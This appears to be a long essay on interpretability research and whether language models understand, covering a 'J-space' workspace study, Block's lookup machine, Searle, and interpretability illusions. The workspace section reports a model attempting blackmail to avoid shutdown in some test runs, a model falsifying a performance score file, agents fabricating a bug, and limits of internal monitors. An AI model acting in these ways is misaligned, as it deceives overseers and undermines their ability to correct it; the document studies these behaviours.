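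Some information enters the J-space only when a question calls for it. One example is the character count that a model uses to decide where to break a line. While Sonnet 4.5 was only continuing a text with lines of fixed width, no numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping any counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. Numbers also appeared when they asked for the first letter of the count, spelled out, and the swap changed that answer from F to S. So the model can use information that it isn't in a position to report, and can make it reportable when asked.

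The researchers then disabled the J-space more broadly. They removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every token across a band of layers, except those for words the model was likely to produce next. The model could still classify sentiment, judge grammar, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage about as well as before. But its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero in the most extensive version of the experiment. Its performance on translation, summaries, sonnets and open trivia questions dropped well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5.

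The trivia result partly conflicts with Anthropic's summary, which lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space. That seems to be true when the model can choose from several options, but not always when it has to produce the fact itself. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space. They suggest a working definition of "automatic" tasks in a language model as those that don't need the J-space, but that definition can't also explain why a task is automatic.

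### Is it a global workspace?

The paper's title refers to a theory of how the brain makes information conscious. Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 that the brain contains many specialised processors that work unconsciously and in parallel. In his theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to all of them. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache later developed a version based on neurons with long-range connections.

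The J-space has some of the structure this theory predicts. Coherent words appear in it from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the layers. In that range, MLP blocks amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. A few attention heads specialise in copying J-space content from one token to another. When Gurnee and colleagues disabled the top 1 per cent of these heads, the model went from reporting an injected concept 54 per cent of the time to 9 per cent, although its top prediction changed for only 5 per cent of tokens in ordinary text. Disabling random heads didn't reduce the reports.

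Anthropic invited outside experts to comment before publication. Dehaene and Naccache call the finding "a landmark in consciousness research", but their reservations about the draft included a lack of clear evidence for ignition, their term for the way a stimulus enters human awareness either suddenly and completely or not at all. An experiment in the final version partly addresses this. The researchers replaced a country's name with a mathematical blend of two countries. In the early layers, the activations reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about the layer where the J-space begins, they switched sharply to one country or the other.

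Dehaene and Naccache also thought that 25 active vectors was a lot, given that human working memory holds three or four items. In later tests, the model read a list of unrelated words, and only about six of them were in the J-space at any point, with only one or two in any single layer. Many of the 25 vectors seem to describe different aspects of the same idea.

In another experiment, based on a test used on people, the model read about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and then had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing "France" from the early part of the J-space's range barely affected the model's ability to name France, but made it fail about five times as often when it was supposed to avoid France. The model apparently needs the representation there to suppress the obvious answer.

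Some of the remaining differences are substantial. The brain sustains its workspace through signals that circulate, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers once per token. A model also has no body, and its weights don't change to store memories of a conversation. The praise deserves some caution as well, because the result supports the commentators' own theory. (Dehaene discloses that he used Claude Opus 4.8 to help with the first draft of the commentary.)

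*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) also includes a more sceptical response by Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI. They find strong evidence that some representations are available for report and reasoning, while many more are not. But they doubt that the paper has established a unified system, because the representations might become available through separate mechanisms and have little to do with one another. Butlin and colleagues also point out that the lens selects vectors for their influence on the output, which makes their wide influence inside the model less surprising. And the paper has no evidence of specialised modules for a workspace to connect.

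Neel Nanda's commentary in the same collection includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model. Gurnee and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which other groups used the logit lens to find an intermediate step that the model had not written out and to redirect the answer. The basic phenomenon therefore occurs in models other than Claude, and more than one laboratory has found it. Anthropic has released code for the lens, but not Claude's weights.

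### What the authors claim about consciousness

The claim concerns access consciousness, which philosophers define by function. A thought is access-conscious if one can report it, reason with it and use it to guide actions. Phenomenal consciousness is the capacity to have experiences. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space has several functions associated with access consciousness, but they take no position on whether Claude has experiences. Anthropic says the experiments don't show that it does, and doubts whether any experiment could settle the question.

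The J-space seems to support writing about experience in general, so its role in Claude's descriptions of itself is not evidence that those descriptions are accurate. When the researchers asked Claude models to narrate their stream of consciousness, they found "thinking", "feeling" and "conscious" in the J-space as the models wrote. With the J-space suppressed, the models still wrote fluently but in a flat, mechanical style. Suppressing it had the same effect when the models described a person waiting by the phone for dreaded news.

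The commentators disagree about the implications. Dehaene and Naccache believe that being conscious of something means that it has entered a workspace. They expect that once science has explained the processing in enough detail, no separate question about experience will remain. Butlin and colleagues would only modestly increase their estimate of the chance that language models have experiences. They remain very uncertain, partly because theories of human consciousness try to explain what separates conscious from unconscious states in people, and so may leave out conditions that every human brain meets and a language model doesn't, such as being made of living cells.

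### Reading written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is sometimes part of the computation. Sonnet 4.5 did much better on mathematical word problems with its J-space suppressed when it could write out the steps than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues infer that the text then holds intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to keep in the J-space. A single pass through the model has a fixed number of layers, so a long enough chain of steps has to go through the text. Written steps should therefore be most informative when the model could not have reached the answer without them.

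In a test of blackmail, a model's written reasoning reflected a real cause of its behaviour. The model, acting as an email assistant, learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It wrote that the situation was a test in 71 per cent of runs, and it never attempted blackmail. When the researchers removed words such as "fake" and "fictional" from the J-space, it wrote this in only 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Its suspicion was therefore one reason it declined, but not the only one, since it still declined in the large majority of runs, often on ethical grounds.

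A model's text can also leave out much of its processing. In an audit, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file containing it. While the model typed the false values, the word "manipulation" appeared in the J-space. The word fits what the model was doing, but it isn't enough to establish the model's intention.

In another experiment, the researchers had Sonnet 4.5 choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then began a new answer on its behalf with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" was prominent in the J-space just after the choice, yet in 88 per cent of cases the model then argued for the rejected option. This resembles choice blindness, a human example that Dehaene and Naccache mention, in which people defend a choice they didn't make.

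Training a model on explanations can also change behaviour that the explanations don't describe. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it on suitable reflections but not on the tasks themselves. They then tested it, without interruptions, on summaries of work in which an agent had fabricated a software bug. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Words such as "honestly" and "truth" had become more active in the J-space, and removing these and related words raised the score to 0.22. On a second test, which involved hidden instructions to deceive users, removing the words reversed only part of the improvement. The results support the idea that a model reasons partly with representations of what it might say, even when it doesn't say it.

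Gurnee and colleagues do not consider the lens sufficient for monitoring a model, because a well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the J-space, as line breaking does. In late 2026, a model's written reasoning was therefore still useful but incomplete evidence of its computation. The lens could reveal some of what the written reasoning left out, but not reliably all of it.

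## Do these findings show that models understand?

A teacher tests whether a student understands arithmetic by setting problems and checking the answers. Alan Turing's test applies the same principle to machines. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. If good answers were enough to establish understanding, we could tell whether a language model understands without looking inside it.

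### A machine that looks up every reply

The classic argument that good answers aren't enough comes from the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block imagined an hour-long typed conversation between a judge and a machine. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. A large team of programmers lists every conversation in which the second speaker's replies make sense, perhaps by working out what a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine randomly picks a listed conversation that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence.

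This machine would pass Turing's test, yet Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves onto the other's board. The man seems brilliant until we learn his method. Block concludes that intelligence, by which he means roughly having thought or reason, depends partly on the processing behind the behaviour. If the same is true of understanding, interpretability can provide evidence about it that conversation can't.

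*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour gives it away, and not its inner processes. But Block stipulates that every reply is sensible, so a critic has to find some other fault in what it says. A more obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block himself guesses that there are $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of 20 words. For a conversation of 100 sentences, the number of possibilities is then

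$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that the machine only has to be conceivable, because he is asking what intelligence is and not what engineers can make.

### Is a language model such a machine?

No language model can be a lookup table with a reply to every possible input, because even a trillion parameters are too few to store one. In a more serious version of the comparison, a model stores pieces of its training text, along with statistics about which words follow which. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) call this the deflationary view in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. On this view, a model completes "The best pet is a" by tallying how often "dog" and "cat" came next in its training text, and has no grasp of pets.

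Some of the mechanisms are hard to fit into this picture. Early in training, the network that learned to add modulo 113 was close to Block's machine because it answered from memory. But the finished network also gave the right answer for nearly all the pairs it had not seen, which a table of the pairs it had seen would not contain. Othello-GPT chose suitable moves on boards that no legal game could produce. And when researchers replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal representation of Texas with that of California, the model answered a question about Dallas with "Sacramento".

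Models can also memorise. Beckmann and Queloz report a study by Merullo and colleagues (2025), who measured how much a model's average error rises when its weights change slightly. Changing a weight that serves many kinds of input raises the average noticeably, while changing one that matters for only a few barely affects it. When Merullo and colleagues removed components that mattered for only a few kinds of input, the model lost much of its ability to recite text and answer questions from memory. It largely kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a passage in the prompt. So a language model seems to contain both something like Block's table and more general machinery that can work without it.

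Block's programmers deserve the credit for their machine's replies because they thought of every one, whereas nobody wrote a language model's replies in advance, although millions of people wrote the text it learned from. Block allows that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems could have its own intelligence, just as a child's intelligence belongs to the child even if the parents did much to develop it. The rotation method is a good candidate for a product of the model's own intelligence, because the training data contained only symbols and answers.

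Still, showing that a model isn't a lookup table doesn't show that it understands. Block says his machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence needs, but admits he can't say what this richness is. He also describes a machine that calculates the path of every particle in someone's body to predict what that person would type. It has no stored replies, but he thinks it arguably isn't intelligent either.

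### Can symbols mean anything to a machine?

Some philosophers deny that any computer program understands, whatever its mechanism. The standard example is John Searle's Chinese room argument, from 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of instructions for handling Chinese characters. People pass questions in, and by following the instructions he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding a word of them. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position.

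Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Term Paper Topics*, a page for philosophy students, breaks the argument into steps. Thoughts are about things by their own nature, which philosophers call original intentionality. Marks on paper have a borrowed kind, because they are about something only if someone takes them to be. Thinking requires original intentionality. Running a program is manipulating symbols by rules, which gives at most the borrowed kind, so running a program is not enough for thinking.

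No circuit could refute Searle's argument, since a circuit is also a set of rules for manipulating numbers. Even if researchers found a flawless map of the world in a language model, Searle could treat it as part of the instruction book. Any evidence against the argument would have to address its premise that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding, and interpretability can't test that premise by finding better-organised symbols.

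Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a model can't learn meaning from the form of language alone. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) describes them as "completely dismissive" of the idea that language models understand anything. In a related 2021 paper, Bender and other colleagues argued that a language model's text isn't based on an intention to communicate, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind, because the training data never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) quotes this argument and compares it with Hilary Putnam's example of an ant that happens to trace a likeness of Winston Churchill in the sand. The ant has never seen Churchill, and the people who recognise him supply the meaning.

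Unlike Searle's argument, this one contains a claim that researchers can test, that training on form can't produce a model of the world. Othello-GPT and the taxi model count against it, because both learned only from lists of symbols yet developed an internal map that guides their output. A defender could reply that a list of moves completely determines an Othello board, while no amount of text determines what coffee tastes like. This seems a fair limit on the evidence, but it is a weaker position than the original. The argument also applies less directly to models that take in pictures, such as the one with a feature that responds to both photographs and descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Nothing found inside a model so far, including a plan to end a line with "rabbit", comes close to settling whether it intends to communicate.

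### More than one kind of understanding

Others doubt that the question has a single answer. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, survey the dispute over whether models understand language "in any humanlike sense". *Understanding Understanding* notes that they don't define understanding themselves and that they conclude the field should define different modes of it, some of which may belong to machines and not to people. Keller and Eisenmann nevertheless take from Mitchell and Krakauer a description of human understanding as causal knowledge about concepts and how they relate.

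Keller and Eisenmann also cite a 2026 paper by Chen and colleagues that separates ability-based accounts of understanding from model-based ones. On ability-based accounts, a machine understands if it does well enough at the relevant tasks, while model-based accounts also require suitable internal representations. Block's machine understands only on an ability-based account. The taxi model that learned from shortest routes is a real example of the same split, because nearly all its routes were valid although it had learned very little of the street map. It also shows that the choice of tasks matters, since a few forced detours were enough to reveal how poorly it knew the map.

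Beckmann and Queloz, who had also worked on the taxi map, propose the most detailed model-based account. They start from the idea, which they trace to Wittgenstein and others, that understanding consists in seeing connections. They then distinguish grades of understanding by the kind of connection that a network represents:

| Grade | What the network connects | Their main example |
|---|---|---|
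| Conceptual | Many appearances of one thing | The Golden Gate Bridge feature |
| State of the world | Separate things that make up a fact or situation | Othello-GPT's board |
| Principled | Many facts that follow from one rule | Modular addition by rotation |

This scheme makes the question answerable for a given task. Beckmann and Queloz consider it too vague to ask whether "language models" understand, because one model may work out some answers and recite others. They regard the addition network as having principled understanding because it relies on true geometric facts, replaces many memorised sums with one method and extends that method to new cases. But a pocket calculator also adds by a compact, general method, and few people would say that it understands addition. Unlike the calculator, the network learned its method from examples, so the case for treating the two differently depends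 largely on whether it matters how a system acquired its method.

The Othello model trained on championship games took distant squares into account when it chose a move, as expert players do, and some researchers count this as a sign of deeper understanding. But a model can apparently do this and still have a fragile grasp of the rules. Vafa and colleagues found that the same kind of network failed as soon as a game departed from the moves it would have chosen, while the version that considered only the squares that determine whether a move is legal coped with almost any departure.

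Beckmann and Queloz call the understanding in the addition network crystallised, because its circuit no longer changes after training. They are more doubtful about fluid understanding, the ability to work out a new rule on the spot. Their evidence is that models at the time struggled with ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. But these puzzles test behaviour, so even a perfect score wouldn't show how a model found the rules.

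The next table groups some of the findings by the claim they are evidence against. "Human-like reasoning" here means taking roughly the steps a person would take.

| Finding | Against a stored table? | Against human-like reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| A small network adds unseen pairs by rotation | Yes | Yes |
| Othello-GPT uses an internal board | Yes | Partly, since many local rules fill it in |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin | Yes | No |
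| Claude 3.5 Haiku adds along two parallel paths | Mostly, although one path includes a small table | Yes |
| Removing some weights mainly affects recitation | No, it supports a partial table | No |

Someone who thinks understanding is purely an ability can disregard all five findings, because only the model's answers count. Someone who agrees with Searle can also disregard them, because in his view no arrangement of symbols is enough for understanding.

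### Does an unfamiliar mechanism rule out understanding?

People sometimes conclude that a model doesn't understand addition because it doesn't carry the 1. Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf call this Type-II anthropocentrism. Grzankowski and colleagues describe it as the tendency to assume that a model's solution can't be general if it differs from the human one, even when the model performs at least as well as people.

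Block rejected the same inference in the paper that introduced his machine. He imagines that we meet Martians, trade with them, enjoy their films and publish in their journals. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work very differently from ours, as if two teams of engineers had made different design decisions throughout. Block thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to decide that the Martians were never intelligent. This is consistent with his verdict on the table machine, because he claims only that some kinds of processing can't produce intelligence, not that just one kind can.

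An unfamiliar mechanism therefore counts against understanding only if it is also deficient. The rotation method gives the right answer for every pair, and carrying digits is only one of several correct ways to add. By contrast, the mechanism in the taxi model trained on shortest routes failed after a wrong turn, when knowledge of the streets would have helped.

A broader version of the inference is that a model can't understand because it only multiplies matrices, or only predicts the next word. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that such an explanation rules out understanding only if it competes with the explanation in terms of understanding and is the better of the two. We can explain a person's behaviour by what they believe or by what their neurons do, and most people accept both. Next-word prediction doesn't obviously exclude reasoning either. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates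 is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both a next-word task and a problem in logic. And "it multiplies matrices" explains every possible output equally well, so we can't use it to predict what the model can do. If we explain a model's outputs by saying that it keeps track of people's beliefs, we can predict that it will pass further tests of that ability.

This reply works well against general remarks about matrices, but less well against specific findings. If Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a suggested answer, as it did in one case, that explanation does compete with the claim that it calculated the result. Grzankowski and colleagues themselves accept that some explanations of this type succeed. Models learn from a great deal of text in which people describe their experiences, and this may be all we need to explain why a model describes experiences too. They therefore defend attributing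 beliefs and knowledge to models in some cases, while advising more caution about consciousness. (Two of the four authors work at Google, which sells language models.)

### Shortcuts in people and in models

Critics often cite models' failures as evidence that they don't understand. If a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, the tutor will suspect that the student memorised the answers. Language models have failed in similar ways. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test by Tomer Ullman in which someone finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn. GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, correctly predicted that the person would expect chocolate. But when Ullman made the bag transparent, the model often still predicted that the person would expect chocolate, even though they could now see the popcorn. Ullman concluded that such models probably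 don't represent other people's beliefs.

However, a failure can have more than one cause. Pi and colleagues found that many of these errors disappeared when they stated explicitly that a person can see what is inside a transparent bag. The model may have had more trouble with what transparency implies than with reasoning about beliefs. Miscounting the letters in "strawberry" has a similar explanation, since the model receives the word as a few tokens rather than separate letters. Grzankowski and colleagues think this is more like a perception problem than a reasoning problem.

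They also point out that people make similar errors. People readily answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's. After studying a list with words like "bed", "tired" and "dream", many confidently remember having seen "sleep", which wasn't on it. Psychologists take these errors as evidence that people use mental shortcuts, not that they can't reason or remember. Language models have made a mistake much like the one about Moses. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says "that boy is my son". The intended answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Some models gave this answer even when the riddle had been changed so that the mother died. It looks like a double standard to treat the human mistake as a quirk and the model's as proof that it understands nothing.

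The charge is fair when critics rely on a few isolated failures. Keller and Eisenmann add that cognitive abilities come in degrees and vary between people, so a failure need not mean that an ability is entirely absent. But Beckmann and Queloz argue that a difference between people and models justifies treating them somewhat differently. A language model has so much capacity that it can keep many mechanisms for the same task, good and bad, and run them in parallel. It completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" by at least two routes, one that makes sports in general more likely answers and one that links Jordan to basketball. Beckmann and Queloz compare the model's answer to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary widely in expertise and seldom consult one another.

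Researchers have found a circuit that correctly follows the form of a logical argument, but other mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can outweigh it. The model is then less likely to accept that some apples are institutions than that all apples are fruits, even when both conclusions follow from the premises. Beckmann and Queloz believe that people can notice such a conflict, override the shortcut of judging by content, and look for a few principles that explain many facts. If so, good answers from a person are better evidence of understanding than equally good answers from a model.

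That conclusion seems right for models whose mechanisms nobody has examined. The contrast with people is less certain, because Beckmann and Queloz compare measured circuits in models with a general description of human thought at its best. People often fail to override their shortcuts, as the question about Moses shows. Grzankowski and colleagues also cite evidence that language models reproduce some human biases.

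*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that models should not be faulted for failing to report their activations. Someone who asks "why did you say that?" usually wants reasons that support the answer, and people don't report what their neurons did either. This is a good defence of many of the explanations that models give, but only a partial defence of Claude's account of addition. Carrying the 1 is a good reason to believe that 36 + 59 is 95, but the researchers had asked how Claude found the answer, and its reply to that question was false.

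### Does a human-like representation establish understanding?

Beckmann and Queloz accept that finding a recognisable concept inside a network is not enough to show that the network understands it. Any system that compresses text efficiently will have internal variables that correlate with things in the world. A variable can correlate with the Golden Gate Bridge without being about the bridge, just as the mercury level in a thermometer correlates with the weather without being about it.

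They therefore look for further evidence. The feature should respond to the bridge in many forms, and more strongly to that bridge than to other famous landmarks. The model should also use the feature to produce its answers. The Golden Gate feature in Claude 3 Sonnet passed these tests reasonably well. On some philosophical accounts, it must also be possible to misapply a concept, which requires a standard for using it correctly. Beckmann and Queloz argue that training can supply this standard because it preserves internal states for what they contribute to good predictions, much as evolution preserves hearts because they pump blood. If a state's function is to represent the bridge, a model makes an error when it activates that state for itself and describes itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

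A sceptic can still object that we can find something in a system without the system representing it. An expert could locate jet streams in a climate simulation's numbers, but no part of the program stands for a jet stream, and nobody would say that the program understands them. Beckmann and Queloz answer that Othello-GPT's board is different because each square has its own directions in the activations, and changing them changes the moves. They also found that neighbouring squares tend to have neighbouring directions, so a plot of the directions resembles the board. They are careful about this last result because they didn't test whether the network uses the arrangement, and Li and colleagues had seen a weaker version of it in probes trained on random data about the moves.

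The strongest part of the reply is therefore that models causally use their representations, but this doesn't guarantee competence. The random-walk taxi model represented the correct intersection even on pairs of routes where it then failed the test. An overall organisation similar to that of the human mind isn't conclusive either, and Dehaene and colleagues advise caution in comparing Claude's J-space with the human mind.

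How much likeness is necessary depends on what understanding consists of. Grzankowski and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with belief. People usually feel some discomfort when evidence contradicts what they believe. If this discomfort is part of having a belief, a model that stores a fact and reasons with it doesn't believe anything. If the discomfort only accompanies belief in humans, the model may qualify. But a very loose definition would also count a chess computer as having beliefs. Researchers would still have to choose between these definitions even if they could trace every circuit in the model.

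## How can a convincing explanation be wrong?

Researchers can test whether a method recovers mechanisms by trying it on a machine that people already understand. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied common neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers. Using a simulation of the chip, they recorded all 3,510 transistors while it started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

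Electrical engineers can explain this chip at every level. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the parts needed to carry it out, such as an adder. The adder is made of logic gates, each of which is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the methods would lead to an explanation like this.

They first disabled one transistor at a time, much as interpretability researchers ablate one component at a time. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors prevented all the games from starting, while disabling any one of 1,565 others made no difference. Another 186 were each necessary for only one game, but no transistor is specialised for a game. Each carries out a simple operation that any program might use, so it would be a mistake to call one of the 186 a "Donkey Kong transistor".

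The other methods did little better. The activity of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. A statistical test for influence between regions found some real connections and missed others. Another method reduced all the activity to six patterns, some of which correctly matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory, but these matches hardly help explain how the chip computes. None of the methods uncovered the hierarchy of instructions, adders and gates.

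Chips differ from brains and from neural networks, and Jonas and Kording acknowledge that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. Interpretability researchers can come closer to that condition by choosing prompts that differ in just one name. But the measurements of the chip were accurate, and only the obvious interpretation was wrong. The same can happen with a neural network, where nobody has an engineers' explanation to check the interpretation against.

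### A neuron whose meaning depends on the data

Researchers often label a neuron by reading the texts that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues did this for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In texts from the question-and-answer site Quora, neuron 221 responded most to questions about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia sentences, it responded most to sentences that began with a date. In novels, it responded most to sentences about people taking something out of a pocket or a briefcase. Each data set alone would have suggested a clear and convincing label, but the three labels would have been different.

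Neuron 221 was not unusual. Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had selected each set. The table shows how often both annotators found one:

| How the ten sentences were selected | Sets with a pattern |
|---|---|
| Highest activation of one neuron | 80% |
| Highest activation along a random direction | 82% |
| At random | 14% |

The comparison with random sentences suggests that the patterns are real. But random directions, which mix all the neurons in arbitrary proportions, produced patterns just as often as individual neurons did. Across the four data sets, the annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron.

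Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the ten furthest out in any direction tend to be neighbours with something in common. Each data set also occupies its own region, so the group furthest out differs between data sets. The annotators' imagination played a part too. One reported 40 patterns in 25 sets of sentences, while another reported 23 patterns in 40 sets.

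Some directions did have a consistent meaning, though the top ten sentences were a poor guide to them. The researchers divided the sentences into five groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. If the order were random, this would happen in $2/5! = 1.7$ per cent of cases. It happened for 23 to 30 per cent of the pairs of neurons and words in a single data set. In all four data sets, it happened for 1.9 per cent of pairs, compared with about one in 13 million if the order in each were random.

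The study is less relevant to the dispute over whether neurons have single meanings than its title might suggest. Its "neurons" are the coordinates of BERT's final list of numbers for a sentence, which are more like coordinates of the residual stream than neurons in an MLP block. There was little reason to expect each of these coordinates to stand for one concept. Still, a label for an MLP neuron that is based on one kind of text may also fail on another.

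### Patching that opens a dormant route

Self-repair can make an ablation understate what a component does. Patching can produce the opposite error and give a component credit for something it doesn't do, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* The problem arises when researchers patch a single direction $v$ within a component. If the component's activations are $a_A$ and $a_B$ on two prompts, patching from A into B along a direction of length 1 gives

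$$a_B' = a_B + (v \cdot a_A - v \cdot a_B)\,v$$

Researchers often use an algorithm to search for the direction that changes a model's answer in the way they want. If the search succeeds, it seems natural to conclude that the model stores the relevant information along that direction.

Consider a component with only two numbers. Its activation is $(1, 0)$ on prompt A and $(-1, 0)$ on prompt B, and the rest of the network reads only the second number. The first number differs between the prompts but has no influence, while the second could influence the answer but is always 0. Patching the whole component from A into B changes its activation to $(1, 0)$, which leaves the answer as it was. But if we patch along the diagonal, $v = (0.71, 0.71)$, we get

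$$(-1, 0) + 1.41 \times (0.71, 0.71) = (0, 1)$$

The second number is now 1, which it never is on either prompt, so the answer can change. The component seems to pass on information about which prompt the network received, although it doesn't do so in normal operation. Makelov and colleagues say the patch has activated a dormant pathway.

This can easily happen in MLP blocks. A block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons and writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 independent directions of neuron activity have no effect on the block's output. In sentences like the one about John and Mary, Makelov and colleagues found a direction in one block that seemed to encode the position of the names, but Wang and colleagues had found that this block contributes almost nothing to the task. Similarly, a small change to a layer's weights can change a model's answer to a factual question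 even if that layer never stored the original fact, so a successful edit doesn't show where the fact was stored.

Makelov and colleagues still consider the method useful in some cases. They also found a direction that represents the position of the names and that the model does use, and they confirmed its role with separate experiments. They argue that patching directions in the residual stream is less likely to mislead.

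Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. The group includes the developers of the search method that Makelov and colleagues criticised. Their first objection is to the test for illusions, which removes the part of a direction that later weights ignore and checks whether patching still works. They apply it to a network with three hidden units that copies its input. For an input $x$, the units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The output depends on $x$ only through the third unit, so $(0, 0, 1)$ is the right direction. Patching along it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Removing the ignored part leaves the direction $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching along that gives only 1.8, so the test would reject a correct explanation.

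Wu and colleagues mention in a footnote that the original code rescales the remaining direction to length 1, which they expect to widen the gap. In this example, rescaling instead removes the gap, because patching along the rescaled direction, $(0, 0.89, 0.45)$, gives exactly 5. Their general point doesn't depend on the example. A direction that a network really uses may include a part that later layers ignore, since nothing in training prevents this.

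Wu and colleagues' second objection is about how to measure success. They count how often a patch changes the answer to the predicted name. For the directions in MLP blocks, this was at most 4.2 per cent of the time, while GPT-2 gets 91.6 per cent of the original sentences right. They often get much higher rates in their own research, such as about 85 per cent in a study of another model, so they interpret 4 per cent as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues measured how much the patch reduced the gap between the two names' logits, which can shrink considerably without changing the answer. That makes Makelov and colleagues' result less dramatic, but many circuit studies rely on logit differences and could mislead researchers in the same way.

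A pathway that no prompt activates can't explain how the model answered an ordinary prompt, although it may matter to someone who wants to steer the model. Researchers who want to explain ordinary behaviour can also patch the whole component and check whether the altered activations resemble any that real prompts produce. Grant and colleagues reported in 2026 that interventions always move activations away from their natural range to some extent, and they developed a form of patching that reduces the shift.

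### Features in an untrained network

Even a finding that holds up across data sets may have nothing to do with what a model learned. In 2025, Heap and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to extract features that looked interpretable from transformers that had random weights and so had learned nothing.

An untrained transformer still receives real text, and each token has its own random list of numbers. The residual stream carries that list forward, so an autoencoder could find a direction that is active whenever a particular word appears. The label for such a feature would be accurate, but the regularity would come from the text.

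Image research had a similar problem earlier, with methods meant to highlight the pixels behind a network's decision. A 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues, cited by Makelov and colleagues, found that one popular group of these methods gave much the same results whether or not the network had been trained.

Large searches can also find patterns by chance. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) alludes to a brain-imaging experiment in which a standard analysis found apparent activity in a dead salmon. The analysis made thousands of comparisons without correcting for their number. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so if a researcher tests each one at the usual 5 per cent threshold, about seven will pass even if none has any role in the task.

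The right baseline depends on the claim. Researchers have to compare a neuron with random directions to show that it is special, but a claim about what a model learned requires a comparison with an untrained network. Li and colleagues used an untrained network as a baseline when they probed Othello-GPT for the state of the board.

The result for random transformers shows that a plausible label is too weak a test of whether a feature is meaningful, because features from random networks can pass it. It doesn't show that the features of trained models are meaningless. A better test is to change a feature and check whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted, since an untrained network has no sensible behaviour to change.

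### Several explanations for one network

A more fundamental problem is that two explanations may both pass the tests. Here is a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Its hidden units and output are

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

| Inputs | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ |
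|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

One explanation is that the network does arithmetic. It adds the inputs modulo 2 by counting the ones and subtracting 2 if there are two. Another is that it does logic. It uses $h_1$ to represent "at least one" and $h_2$ to represent "both", and answers yes if the first is true and the second is false.

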